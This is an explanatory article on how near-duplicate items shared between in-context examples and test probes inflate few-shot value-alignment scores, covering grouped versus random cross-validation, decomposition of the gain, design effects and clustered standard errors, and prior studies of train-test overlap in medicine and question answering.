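# Near-duplicate leakage in few-shot evaluations of value alignment

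## What few-shot value alignment measures and how near-duplicates enter the test

Few-shot value alignment is a way of steering a language model towards the values of a particular person or group by placing a few solved cases in its prompt, without changing the model's weights (the numbers set during training). If the cases show a medic who always treats children first, researchers hope the model will infer that priority and apply it to new casualties. They test the method by asking the model further questions and counting how often its choice matches the one the person or group would make.

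The count can mislead when the solved cases and the test questions are too similar. Makers of decision datasets often write several questions around one story, or fill one template with different names and details. If some of these questions are among the solved cases and others are in the test, a model can find the matching case and repeat its answer. This raises the score whether or not the model would apply the value to an unfamiliar case. The size of this effect in practice is uncertain because no published study appears to have scored the same few-shot alignment method with and without the overlap.

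### How a test runs

Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, ran a test that includes every step of a few-shot value alignment evaluation. They used the Moral Integrity Corpus, a collection of morally charged questions from the forum AskReddit with chatbot replies, which annotators had labelled for six moral concerns such as care, loyalty and authority. They set aside 296 questions as the example pool, the solved cases from which a prompt may draw, and 336 others as the test. Each test question is a probe, a single question on which the model must give a decision or judgment.

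The alignment target specifies the values the model should match. It can be a person whose choices the tester knows, or a high or low level of one attribute. Adams and colleagues used a list of up to six numbers between 0 and 1, one for each moral concern.

For each probe, a program searched the pool for the five most similar questions, using BERT, an older language model that converts text into vectors, to measure similarity. The five also had to cover every score level for the relevant concern. They became the in-context examples, which are solved cases included in the prompt. *In-context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual layout as $q_1 a_1 \ldots q_k a_k q_*$, where $k$ questions, each followed by its answer, precede the probe, which has no answer.

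In simpler tests the model names an option directly. Adams and colleagues instead had it score every reply on each concern, and a formula chose the reply nearest the target:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_{y} \sqrt{\sum_a \left(s_a(y) - t_a\right)^2}$$

Here $s_a(y)$ is the model's score for reply $y$ on concern $a$, and $t_a$ is the target's value for that concern. Replacing the model's scores with the annotators' gives the correct reply. Alignment accuracy is the share of probes on which the model picks the reply closest to the target. Adams and colleagues left out ties.

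A tester also needs a zero-shot baseline, the same model and target with no in-context examples. A three-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 53.2 per cent accuracy without examples and 55.1 per cent with five, across all 117,649 possible targets. Adams and colleagues describe the examples as a rubric that helps the model score replies. Matching cases in the pool could also produce a gain, and a tester cannot distinguish the two explanations by accuracy alone.

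### One pair of triage probes

Triage, the decision about which casualty to treat first, suits these tests because people with different values choose differently. *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2024) calls the choice between two patients a "deceptively simple probe" of values, with no single gold standard. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) introduces a triage dataset whose attributes include moral desert, the tendency to favour patients who have more moral merit. In a demonstration of *ALIGN* (2025), a software system for comparing decision-makers based on language models, a model given a target of high moral desert prioritised a person who had tried to stop a thief over the thief.

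Now take an invented template, a fixed text with slots from which a dataset maker can produce many probes:

> Two people reach your aid station together. Okafor, hurt while pulling a stranger from a burning car, has [injury]. Lind, who caused the crash by driving drunk, has [injury]. You can treat only one of them now. Whom do you treat first?

In one example from the pool, Okafor has a broken forearm and Lind has a gashed thigh. The target is high moral desert, so the stored answer is "Okafor". In the probe, Okafor has cracked ribs and Lind has a burned hand, and the right answer is again "Okafor".

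A model that had inferred the value would compare the two histories and favour the rescuer. But a model with no concept of who deserves what could also answer correctly by copying "Okafor" from an earlier example in the prompt that has almost the same wording. Reusing the answer to a similar example is lookup, whereas generalization means answering correctly on probes that don't closely resemble any example.

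If the examples show the correct choice for the current target, as in one of Adams and colleagues' comparison runs, the tester cannot detect copying by switching the target to low moral desert and checking whether the model changes its choice. The stored answer changes to "Lind" along with the target, so a model that copies it will look perfectly steerable.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) provides direct evidence that language models can work in roughly this way. It traces how three models of three to four billion parameters label sentences with made-up words such as "foo" and "bar". At each label, some components record the preceding sentence's class. When the new sentence arrives, other components match its class against those records and copy the label. Replacing one example's sentence with one of the opposite class cut the odds of the right label about eighteenfold,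 while replacing it with a different sentence of the same class hardly changed them.

So the match depended on the class of the sentence rather than its exact wording. This complicates the simple picture of copying, because a model may use the same mechanism when it applies a value properly. Whether it is applying the value depends on which class it computes. If the class is "the rescuer deserves priority", the copied label is a fair application of moral desert, but if it is "the Okafor and Lind story", the value plays no part. The model gives the same answer to the second probe in both cases.

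*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) offers older evidence against lookup. Models kept up to 95 per cent of the gain from examples when the prompt preserved the format but supplied only the inputs or only the set of labels. A model that ignores which answer belongs to which question cannot look up an answer in the examples. Gao and Gao, however, used invented labels, so the pairing could come only from the prompt. An answer such as "Okafor" or "option B" is closer to an invented label than "positive" is for a film review, so triage tests leave more room for lookup than sentiment tests do.

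### Kinds of near-duplicate

Two items are near-duplicates if they differ only in details that do not change what the question asks. Items that share a source, such as a scenario, cast, template or respondent, form a group, and a probe's siblings are the other items in its group. Siblings are often near-duplicates, but some differ in the detail that decides the answer.

| What the two items share | Does the stored answer carry across? | When it misleads |
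|---|---|---|
| Everything (exact copy) | Yes | Only if the stored label is wrong or the target has changed |
| Meaning, in other words (paraphrase) | Almost always | The rewording alters a fact that matters to the target |
| The scenario, with a new question | Sometimes | "Whom do you treat first?" becomes "Who can wait?" |
| The characters | While they keep their roles | Lind is now the rescuer and Okafor the drunk driver |
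| The template, with new slot values | When the slots do not bear on the target | A slot holds the deciding fact |
| The respondent | As a general leaning | The person's views differ between the two topics |

Whether two probes built from the same template are near-duplicates depends on the target as well as on the text. Suppose the probes describe different injuries. The difference is irrelevant if the target is moral desert, so the probes are near-duplicates. If the target is saving whoever is nearest death, the injuries decide the answer, so the probes are no longer near-duplicates and copying the answer from one to the other can produce an error. A tester therefore cannot mark near-duplicates once for a whole dataset and reuse the marks for every target.

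Scenarios from the same template don't always look alike. *ContextAdapt* (2026), a value-alignment benchmark, starts with templates that name no profession and rewrites each one for several professional fields, matching the type of decision, the conflict of norms and the stakes where possible. Two versions of one template may have few words in common and still call for the same judgment.

*NormBank* (2023) is a collection of social norms built by starting with a behaviour and asking annotators for settings in which people would find it expected, acceptable or out of place. Items that share a behaviour can therefore have different labels, and a model that copies the label of the most similar example will sometimes be wrong. Such items lower the copying model's score, so shared material in a dataset does not by itself mean an inflated result.

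The respondent row is the hardest to judge. *In-Context Personalized Alignment with Feedback History under Counterfactual Evaluation* describes putting a user's earlier feedback in the prompt as a prevalent way to adapt a model to that user. The model is meant to learn about the person from that history, but there is a problem when the history contains an answer to nearly the same question.

### Why retrieval raises the risk

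The tester can fill a prompt with examples drawn at random from the pool or picked for each probe by a search program called a retriever. The retriever gives each example $x_i$ a score for its fit with the probe $x_q$, written $s(x_q, x_i)$ in *Can Jev Improve Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning?* (2026), and keeps the $K$ examples with the highest scores. Existing methods typically base that score on shared words or similar meaning, and siblings from one template have both.

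The difference in exposure is easy to work out. Suppose that a pool of 300 cases contains four siblings of the probe and that the prompt has room for five examples. A random draw includes at least one sibling with probability

$$1 - \binom{296}{5} \bigg/ \binom{300}{5} \approx 0.065,$$

or about one probe in fifteen. A retriever that ranks by wording will put all four siblings at the top, and so into the prompt, for nearly every probe. Retrieval leakage is the name for a search step that brings the answer, or a near-duplicate carrying it, into the prompt. A requirement that the examples cover every score level, like Adams and colleagues', may push some siblings out, but the closest one can stay.

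One prompt that Adams and colleagues print shows a milder case, in which the retrieved solved example shares the probe's topic but not its template. The probe asks whether to end a relationship amicably or burn all bridges, and the example is about threatening to leave a husband who will not make friends. The correct option is B in the example and A in the probe, so copying the letter would fail. If the pool had contained a rewording of the probe, the same search would very likely have found it.

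Training the retriever may add to the risk. *Unraveling the Mechanics of Learning-Based Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning* (2024) hypothesizes that trained retrievers favour examples whose answers resemble the answer to the test item. If so, they select examples partly by the answer the model is supposed to work out.

Close examples also seem to change how models answer. *The Alchemy of Thought* (Narnoli and Surdeanu, 2026) compared three language models with a nearest-neighbour classifier on six text-classification datasets. All were given the same retrieved examples, and the classifier simply took a majority vote among their labels. On news topics with ten examples, the classifier scored 88 per cent and the language models 88 or 89. On film-review sentiment, the classifier scored 72 per cent and the models 90 to 93. The models' labels agreed most with the classifier's where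 the examples were most relevant. Elsewhere the models did better than the classifier, probably because they could draw on their training. The models were small by current standards, and two methods can agree on an easy item simply because both are right. Still, a tester who retrieves close examples is testing models under the conditions where a majority vote among those examples best predicts the models' answers.

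### Overlap in the prompt and overlap in pretraining

Benchmark contamination usually means overlap between test items and the model's training data, including near-duplicates, as *Test of Time* (2025) defines it. That overlap is hard to find. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of Olmo 3 for items that pose the same task as a test question in different words. They found such items for 76 per cent of the questions in one programming benchmark and for all of those in another, and no single standard filter removed more than 6.5 per cent of the matching pairs. Outsiders cannot run this search on most leading models because the training data are not public.

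Testers build every prompt, so they can count the near-duplicates of the test item in each one. Test items seen in pretraining can raise both the zero-shot baseline and the few-shot score, but a near-duplicate in the prompt raises only the few-shot score and so increases the gain that researchers credit to the examples.

Keeping the test set private does not prevent this leakage. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) describe five types of contamination and argue that a private test set prevents only the most direct one, where the item itself is in the training data. Another type is a new item made from a familiar template. The fifth type covers answers that reach the model during the test run, as a near-duplicate in the prompt does, but they have in mind a model that retrieves the answer from the web or from files left in its environment. In a few-shot test,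 the tester's own program puts the near-duplicate in the prompt, so cutting off internet access does not help and the tester has to change how the data is divided. Grouped cross-validation does this by repeating the test several times, each time placing every group of near-duplicates wholly in the example pool or wholly in the test set.

### When answering from a similar case is legitimate

*When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) counts training on one random part of a benchmark and testing on the rest as contamination. Few-shot testers cannot adopt a rule this strict, because in-context examples must come from the same task as the probes in order to illustrate it.

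Some methods rely on similar cases by design. In *Spica*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2024) keep a bank of scenarios rated by members of different political and religious groups, and retrieve from it to steer a model towards one group. They note that retrieving an old scenario for a new one assumes the group's preferences will match in both. They also point to earlier proposals that pair general statements of value with specific examples, like legal precedent. A content-moderation team whose model handles the same few disputes every week wants it to decide them as the team did before. A test full of near-duplicates represents that work fairly, and removing them would understate how well the model will do.

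Angulo and colleagues count prior access as contamination when it lets a system reach the score "by a route other than the capability claimed", and that criterion fits this case. The moderation team can use its accuracy figure to show that its model reproduces past rulings on recurring disputes. The figure would not support a claim that the model has taken on the team's values, because that claim covers disputes unlike any on file. Likewise, a triage model's high score on forty versions of the Okafor and Lind case supports a claim about that case, but leaves open whether the model would favour the more deserving patient in a queue for kidney transplants.

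## What theory says about random and grouped splits

How the tester divides the solved cases determines whether a score supports a claim about familiar cases or unfamiliar ones. A random split usually puts items from the same scenario in both the example pool and the test, so it estimates accuracy on new items from known scenarios. A grouped split keeps all items from a scenario on one side, so it estimates accuracy on new scenarios. Statisticians worked out this difference for models that learn from training data, and their results carry over to few-shot tests if the example pool takes the place of the training data.

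### How the splits work

scikit-learn's *Cross-validation*, part of the user guide to a popular machine-learning library, sets out the standard procedure, k-fold cross-validation. For a few-shot test it runs as follows:

1. Divide the items at random into k parts of about equal size, called folds.
2. Set one fold aside as the test and put the other folds in the example pool.
3. For each probe in the test fold, choose in-context examples from the pool and record whether the model's answer matches the alignment target.
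4. Repeat until every fold has served as the test once, then average the k scores.

A retriever must search only the current pool. If it searches the whole dataset, the split has no effect.

Leave-one-item-out testing is the extreme case, with as many folds as items. The tester uses each item in turn as the probe and all the others as the pool. This is attractive in few-shot work because there are no weights to retrain and the pool stays as large as possible. It also looks strict, since the probe is never among the examples.

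Leave-one-item-out testing removes only the probe from the pool. In a hypothetical dataset of 20 templates with 50 variants each, all 49 siblings of every probe stay in the pool. Random five-fold testing leaves about 39 of them on average, because the rest fall in the probe's own fold. Leave-one-item-out testing therefore leaves more siblings in the pool than any other way of dividing the data.

Grouped k-fold testing changes only the first step, in which the tester assigns whole groups to folds instead of single items. With five folds, each test fold contains four complete templates, and the pool contains the 800 items from the other sixteen. None of those 800 items is a sibling of any probe. A tester who needs a bigger pool can hold out one template at a time, which leaves 950 items. The software needs a group label for every item, and it does not detect near-duplicates that have different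 labels.

### What each split estimates

A small regression example shows why the two kinds of split give different answers. Suppose the quantity to predict is how strongly a person favours one patient over another, on a numerical scale. For item $j$ of template $i$, write

$$y_{ij} = \mu + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij},$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $b_i$ is a shift common to every item from template $i$, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ belongs to the item alone. Let $b_i$ have a variance of 4 across templates and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ a variance of 1.

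If the pool contains 49 siblings, their average predicts the fiftieth item well, with an expected squared error of about 1.02. An item from a new template has no siblings in the pool, so the best guess is the average over the known templates, and the expected squared error is about 5.2. Leave-one-item-out testing would correctly estimate the error for new items from known templates, and leave-one-template-out testing would do so for items from new templates.

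Rabinowicz and Rosset (2019), in *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data*, turn this into a general condition. Call the held-out fold $T_k$ and the remaining data $T_{-k}$. Call the future cases $T_{te}$ and the data available for predicting them $T_{tr}$. Cross-validation gives an unbiased estimate of future error if

$$P_{T_k,\,T_{-k}} = P_{T_{te},\,T_{tr}},$$

that is, if the held-out data stand in the same statistical relation to the rest as future cases will stand to the data then on file. The condition does not require the items to be independent of one another. If future cases come from the same groups as the existing ones, a random split satisfies it. If they come from new groups, a random split fails it, because each held-out value is correlated with its siblings in the training data and a future value would not be.

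Rabinowicz and Rosset work with squared error, whereas alignment accuracy counts right and wrong choices. The condition still applies, because if two pairs of datasets have the same distribution, any measure of success has the same average for both, whatever model makes the predictions. Their formula for correcting the bias is more specialized, but *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models* (2025) extends the approach to classification and deep learning.

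Ecologists had reached a similar rule by a more practical route. In *Cross-validation strategies with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*, Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017) write that a random split may be fair when a model will predict for the same individuals it learned from, but that predictions for new individuals require blocking, or holding out whole groups. One of their cases is a model of where 43 elk in Alberta choose to go. Its performance looked outstanding when they spread each animal's recorded positions over all the folds, but it was notably lower and varied more from fold to fold when they kept each animal in one fold.

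Rabinowicz and Rosset cite Roberts and colleagues as an example of the mistaken belief that ordinary cross-validation never suits correlated data. This criticism is only partly fair, because Roberts and colleagues explicitly make an exception for known groups. But they also recommend blocking wherever data are correlated, which would include the cases they exempt.

The choice of split can also change which method performs better. Adin, Krainski and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic cross-validation in structured models*, simulated 2,000 successive surface temperatures, each with a distorted reading of solar radiation. They compared a model that predicts temperature from the radiation reading with one that relies on neighbouring temperatures. When they left out single points, the neighbour-based model did better, with a mean squared error of 0.116 against 0.125. When they left out each point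 together with the points most correlated with it, the neighbour-based model's error rose to about 0.30, while the radiation model's barely changed, at 0.126. The radiation model was also clearly better at forecasting 100 steps ahead, where no neighbouring temperatures are available.

The neighbour-based model is reasonably similar to a prompting method that relies on siblings. A tester who compares two such methods under a random split could choose the one that does worse on new scenarios.

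### Splitting the gain into two parts

Researchers usually report few-shot alignment as a gain over the zero-shot baseline, and simple algebra shows how siblings enter that gain. Let $q$ be the share of probes whose prompt contains at least one sibling. On those probes, let $a_s$ be the accuracy with examples and $z_s$ the accuracy without them. Let $a_n$ and $z_n$ be the same quantities for probes whose prompt contains no sibling. The overall gain is the average over both sets of probes:

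$$G = q(a_s - z_s) + (1-q)(a_n - z_n) = q\,g_s + (1-q)\,g_n.$$

Here $g_s$ is the gain with a sibling in the prompt and $g_n$ the gain without one. Rearranging gives

$$G = g_n + q\,(g_s - g_n).$$

The term $g_n$ is the gain the examples would give if no prompt contained a sibling. The rest of the gain depends on siblings, and its share of the total is $q(g_s - g_n)/G$.

The earlier example has 20 templates with 50 variants each. If zero-shot accuracy is 55 per cent on all of them, and few-shot accuracy is 85 per cent when the prompt contains a sibling and 60 per cent when it does not, then $g_s$ is 30 points and $g_n$ is 5. The rows below use the same model and dataset and differ only in the split and the choice of examples.

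| How the tester chooses examples | q | Measured gain | Share that depends on siblings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped split, any method | 0 | 5 points | None |
| Leave-one-item-out, 5 random examples | 0.22 | 10.6 points | 53% |
| Leave-one-item-out, 10 random examples | 0.40 | 15 points | 67% |
| Leave-one-item-out, retriever that ranks by wording | 1 | 30 points | 83% |

Two laboratories could therefore report gains of 5 and 30 points for the same method without either making an arithmetic error. The table also shows that going from five random examples to ten raises the measured gain by more than four points, entirely because the prompt is more likely to include a sibling. In a study of how many examples a prompt needs, a reader could easily mistake this increase for evidence that the model infers values better from more examples.

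The invented case leaves out some complications. A prompt with two siblings may help more than a prompt with one, so $g_s$ need not stay constant as $q$ rises. When a retriever picks the examples, the probes without siblings are not a random sample. They may be the oddly worded ones, and zero-shot accuracy may be lower on them too. The formula has separate baselines $z_s$ and $z_n$ because subtracting one overall baseline from both accuracies would attribute a difference in difficulty to the examples.

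For the same reason, a tester should be careful about estimating $g_s$ and $g_n$ by sorting the probes of a single run according to whether a sibling happened to appear. Running every probe twice, once with its siblings in the pool and once without them, is safer because each probe then acts as its own control.

### How much information a thousand probes carry

A grouped split keeps near-duplicates of the test probes out of the prompt, but the test probes still come in groups that share a template. If a model misjudges one version of the Okafor and Lind story, it will probably misjudge many of the others, so fifty right answers on one template are weaker evidence than fifty spread across different templates.

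Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

$$\text{deff} = 1 + (m-1)\rho, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{\text{deff}}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of probes per group. The intraclass correlation $\rho$ measures how alike the scores within a group are. It is 0 if probes in the same group score no more alike than probes from different groups, and 1 if all probes in a group get the same score. The effective sample size $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of independent probes that would give the same precision. With 50 probes per template and $\rho = 0.3$, the design effect is 15.7, so 1,000 probes carry about as much information as 64 independent ones. At 60 per cent accuracy, the standard error is about 6 points, compared with 1.5 if all 1,000 probes were independent.

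Measured values of $\rho$ vary widely. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, found about 0.74 for GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems generated from templates, and a typical value below 0.04 for programming tasks grouped by software project. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance with about 45 question variants per rule, the average was 0.9. For a set of 20 templates with 50 variants each, these values would give effective sample sizes of about 27, 355 and 22, respectively. The minimum, at $\rho = 1$, is 20, or one per template.

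The corrections are large enough to change conclusions. In *DiagnosticIQ*, the margin of error grew from 1.2 to 7.5 points, and three leading models that had scored within a point of each other could no longer be ranked. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, treats each of its 225 scenarios as one unit, even though every model answered each scenario many times. Counting every answer separately would have raised the sample to 6,750 and made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

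The design effect is a planning formula and works best when groups are of similar size. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), which applies it to safety tests built from templates, cautions that putting $n_{\text{eff}}$ into an exact binomial calculation is only a rough approximation. Once results are in, a tester can calculate a clustered standard error from the scores themselves. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for language-model tests:

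$$SE_{\text{clustered}}^2 = SE^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{j \neq k} d_{cj}\,d_{ck}\Big)$$

$SE$ is the ordinary standard error, and $d_{cj}$ is the score on probe $j$ in group $c$ minus the average score. The inner sum adds up the products of these differences for every pair of siblings in a group. If siblings tend to be right or wrong together, most of the products are positive and the error grows, but if they are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the ordinary formula is nearly right. Miller found a clustered error three times the ordinary one on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. On another reading test, the two differed by only 10 per cent. Software such as *evalci* (2026) automates the calculation.

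Miller's paired version is more suitable for measuring a gain over the zero-shot baseline. The tester subtracts the zero-shot score from the few-shot score on each probe, then applies clustering to the differences. When the groups are equal in size, this is close to treating each template's average gain as a single observation.

Suppose the gain in the invented dataset varies across templates with a standard deviation of 15 points. With 20 templates, the standard error is about 3.3 points, so the 5-point gain under a grouped split has a 95 per cent interval of roughly −2 to 12. The tester cannot rule out that the examples have no effect on new templates. If the 25-point difference between the two splits varies by a similar amount, its interval is about 18 to 32. A dataset of this size can therefore be large enough to show that siblings have a large effect but too small to show whether any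 generalization remains without them.

Adding new templates reduces the spread of scores much more than writing more variants of existing ones. At the correlation Qiu found for GSM-Symbolic, doubling the variants per template from five to ten reduced the spread by only about 2 per cent. Over repeated draws, scores on 100 problems from 100 templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points, compared with 9.2 points for 100 problems from ten templates. With ten templates, ordinary 95 per cent intervals contained the true score only about half the time.

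Clustering the errors only partly fixes the problem when there are few groups. Qiu also tried resampling whole templates, which works on the same principle, and the intervals from ten templates contained the true score 85 per cent of the time. In cross-validation, the same solved cases also appear in the prompts of many probes. This links the probes' scores across groups, which Miller's formula does not account for, so the true uncertainty may be larger still.

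### From the gap to lookup

The difference between the two splits shows that accuracy depends on having siblings in the prompt. "The lookup effect" is too narrow a name for this difference, because a sibling can help in more than one way.

Medical researchers disputed this point. Sohrab Saeb and colleagues argued that a diagnostic model should be tested on people whose records are not in its training data, because otherwise it may identify individual patients and match them to their known diagnoses. *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) contains the exchange that followed between Saeb's team and two reviewers.

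Max Little, one of the reviewers, accepted that models can recognize patients but denied that the drop in accuracy proves it. Removing a person's records also changes the mix of data on each side of the split. In one medical dataset that Little examined, each person's values on one measurement differed significantly from everyone else's. If part of the pattern that links the measurements to the disease appears only in the removed person's records, any model will do worse without them, even one that never recognized anybody. Little called this underfitting and considered it an alternative explanation for the Saeb team's results.

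Saeb's team replied that a random split of records from a small group of patients would let a model "diagnose" Parkinson's disease from the length of a person's nose. They seem right about which split suits a diagnostic tool, but their argument does not answer Little's point about causes. A tool can fail on new patients because it memorized the patients it was trained on or because it learned too little from them, and the accuracy figure will be the same in either case.

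Few-shot value alignment has the same ambiguity. Suppose the Okafor and Lind template is the only one in the dataset that sets a rescuer against a wrongdoer. Holding it out removes the near-copies, but it also removes every example that shows how the target person weighs blame. The remaining examples may concern age, rank, or the chance of survival. A model that could have applied "the rescuer deserves priority" to many kinds of rescuers now has no evidence that the person holds this view. Its accuracy falls, and the drop counts as sibling-dependent even though the model copied nothing.

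Some of what a model learns from a sibling is also legitimate to use. A person may think drunk drivers deserve less sympathy than other people who cause accidents, and one example can reveal this about their values. A model that uses it to judge a new drunk-driving case is doing what the method is meant to do, even if both cases come from the same template.

Any solved case gives the model some other benefits, such as showing it how to format an answer. These are present in both $g_s$ and $g_n$, so they cancel out of the comparison. Underfitting is also probably milder here than in Little's medical setting, because a language model already has broad knowledge of moral reasoning from pretraining and does not have to learn the task from the pool. The size of that difference would have to be measured.

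The gap can also be too small. Suppose half the siblings swap the roles of Okafor and Lind, and the retriever is as likely to find a swapped sibling as an unswapped one. A model that only copies the stored name will then be right about half the time on these two-option probes, so $g_s$ may be no higher than $g_n$. Near-duplicates that the tester has put in different groups also shrink the gap, because they let lookup raise the score under the grouped split too.

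So $g_s - g_n$ measures the net effect of having siblings available. A large difference makes lookup a serious possible explanation, particularly if the siblings differ from the probe only in names and injuries and the rest of the pool still illustrates the value. To establish that the model copied, the tester has to change a sibling's answer, or the fact that determines it, and see how the model responds. Little advised running both splits and looking for the cause of any unexpected difference.

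### Are grouped splits too pessimistic?

A separate objection is that the grouped score may understate how well a method will do in use, even if nobody interprets the gap. Roberts and colleagues raised this concern in the same article that recommends blocking. Holding out a block can remove a whole range of conditions from the training data, so the model has to extrapolate in the test when it would not have to in practice. They suggest keeping blocks no larger than necessary and spreading the important conditions evenly across them.

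Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) went much further in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*. They took a map of forest biomass in the Amazon basin as the truth, drew 500 sample points from it, trained a model on them and compared several estimates of the model's error with its actual error over the whole map. They repeated this 500 times for each way of placing the points. When the points were spread evenly or at random, ordinary cross-validation was nearly unbiased. In those cases, the methods that separate training points from test points by distance overstated the error, in one case severely, because they test a model only far from its data, although many places on a real map are close to a sample point.

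The result does not justify random splits of template-made data. When Wadoux and colleagues placed the points in tight clusters, ordinary cross-validation was too optimistic, because every test point had close neighbours in the training data while most of the map had none. Twenty templates with 50 variants each are an extreme case of such clustering. Holding out a template is most like holding out a whole cluster, which Wadoux and colleagues expected to overstate the error but did not test.

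In *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026) repeated the simulation with more ways of placing the sample points. Random cross-validation was reliable only when the points were spread randomly across the map. Blocked cross-validation was generally too pessimistic when the model had to fill gaps between known points. But when the model had to predict for a region with no sample points, even the blocked estimate was too optimistic. A grouped score is therefore not a guaranteed lower limit on accuracy in use, which could fall below it if real triage decisions differ from all 20 templates more than the templates differ from one another.

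*Whole blood gene expression within days after total-body irradiation predicts long term survival in Gottingen minipigs* is a radiation study with three blood samples from each of 24 animals. It describes running both random and grouped splits as best practice, on the grounds that random splits overestimate performance and grouped splits underestimate it. Reporting both is sensible, but the true figure lies between them only when future cases are a mix of familiar and new ones.

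Wadoux and colleagues would avoid the problem by drawing a random sample from the population the model will serve. A content-moderation team can do this by sampling next month's disputes and using its existing file of rulings as the example pool. Nobody has a list of all the decisions to which a person's values might apply, so a tester who wants to make the broader claim cannot draw such a sample and must use some kind of split.

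Linnenbrink and colleagues recommend making the distance between test and training data match the distance the model will face in use. For few-shot tests, the decomposition of the gain offers a simple version of this. If a share $r$ of future cases will have a sibling in the prompt, the expected gain is $r\,g_s + (1-r)\,g_n$. In the invented dataset, a team that expects one case in ten to repeat a known template would predict a gain of 7.5 points. The grouped split's estimate of 5 points would be slightly too low, and the 30 points from leave-one-item-out testing with a retriever would be four times the expected gain.

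## Studies that removed the overlap and measured again

Researchers in medicine, question answering and machine learning have measured how much a score depends on overlap between the test and the material a system can draw on. None of the studies below tested few-shot value alignment, but they give an idea of how large the effect can be and when it is small. Some researchers rebuilt the data without the overlap and ran the system again. Others ran it once and compared its scores on items that overlapped with its scores on items that did not. The second method takes less work, but the items without overlap may be harder, which would also lower their scores.

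### Repeated people and repeated questions

The dispute over patient records grew out of an experiment by Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*. They used phone-sensor recordings of 30 people doing activities such as walking, sitting and lying down, with about 343 records per person. They classified the activity in each record with a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Training and test data overlapped when they included records from the same person, and subject numbers in the dataset identified every overlap.

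When Saeb and colleagues split the records at random, which put each person's records in both the training and test sets, the classifier was wrong on about 2 per cent of test records, whether the data came from two people or thirty. When they kept each person's records in only one of the sets, the error rate was 27 per cent for two people and 9 per cent for thirty. It levelled off at about 7 per cent when they tested on one person at a time and trained on the other 29.

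The 27 per cent figure exaggerates the effect of overlap. With two people, the classifier trains on only one, so the underfitting that Little and colleagues discuss probably explains much of the error. Training on 29 people instead of 30 makes little difference, so the gap between 2 and 7 per cent is a better estimate of how much recognizing the person reduced the error.

Saeb and colleagues also simulated patients so that they could compare both estimates with the true error, which they measured by testing the trained classifiers on ten new simulated people. Each simulated reading combined an effect of the disease, an offset specific to the person and noise specific to the record, much like the template model in the previous section. Splitting by person gave an error rate close to the true one, while splitting by record gave one far too low. The gap was widest with four people and narrowed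 as the number rose to 32, because it is harder to tell many people apart. A dataset built from 20 templates has about as few groups as these simulations, which suggests that its siblings would be easy to recognize.

Saeb and colleagues reviewed 62 papers that predicted clinical outcomes from phones or wearable sensors, and found that 28 had split their data by record. The median error was 5.6 per cent in those papers and 13.0 per cent in the papers that had split by person. The papers covered different conditions and sensors, so the split may not explain the whole difference.

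Question answering is a closer parallel to few-shot testing, because each overlapping item is a question paired with its answer. In *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020) examined three popular collections of factual questions that had been split randomly into training and test sets. There were no exact duplicates, so annotators looked for rewordings by hand. For each of 1,000 test questions per collection, they read up to 50 training questions with a similar answer. Between 28 and 34 per cent of the test questions had an equivalent question in the training data. In a sample of 100 such pairs, 81 differed by only one or two words.

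Lewis and colleagues then scored existing systems separately on each kind of question. These are the percentages of exactly right answers on Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries:

| System | All questions | Repeated question | New question, answer seen in training | New question, new answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| T5-11B | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
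| BART | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Nearest neighbour | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

Fusion-in-Decoder reads 100 retrieved Wikipedia documents before it answers, while T5-11B and BART answer from their weights alone. The nearest-neighbour program only finds the most similar training question and returns its answer, yet it ties with BART overall. BART could answer hardly any question whose answer was missing from its training data, but a reader who saw only its overall score of 26.5 might think it had a modest ability to answer factual questions.

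The overlap can also change which system scores higher. T5-11B does better on repeated questions and Fusion-in-Decoder does better on new ones, so a test with enough repeated questions would wrongly rank T5-11B higher.

Lewis and colleagues did not retrain any system without the repeated questions, so question difficulty may explain some of the drop in scores from left to right. They expect the last column to have few common answers, such as countries and famous people, which would make its questions harder for every system.

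### Text that a search brings in

A system that retrieves text while answering can encounter overlap that was never in its training data. *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers* (Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues, 2023) studied this in RETRO, a language model that looks up passages similar to the text so far and uses them to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Turning retrieval on cut the model's loss, which is lower when it gives the correct token a higher probability, by 11 per cent overall, 42 per cent on computer code and 3 per cent on Wikipedia.

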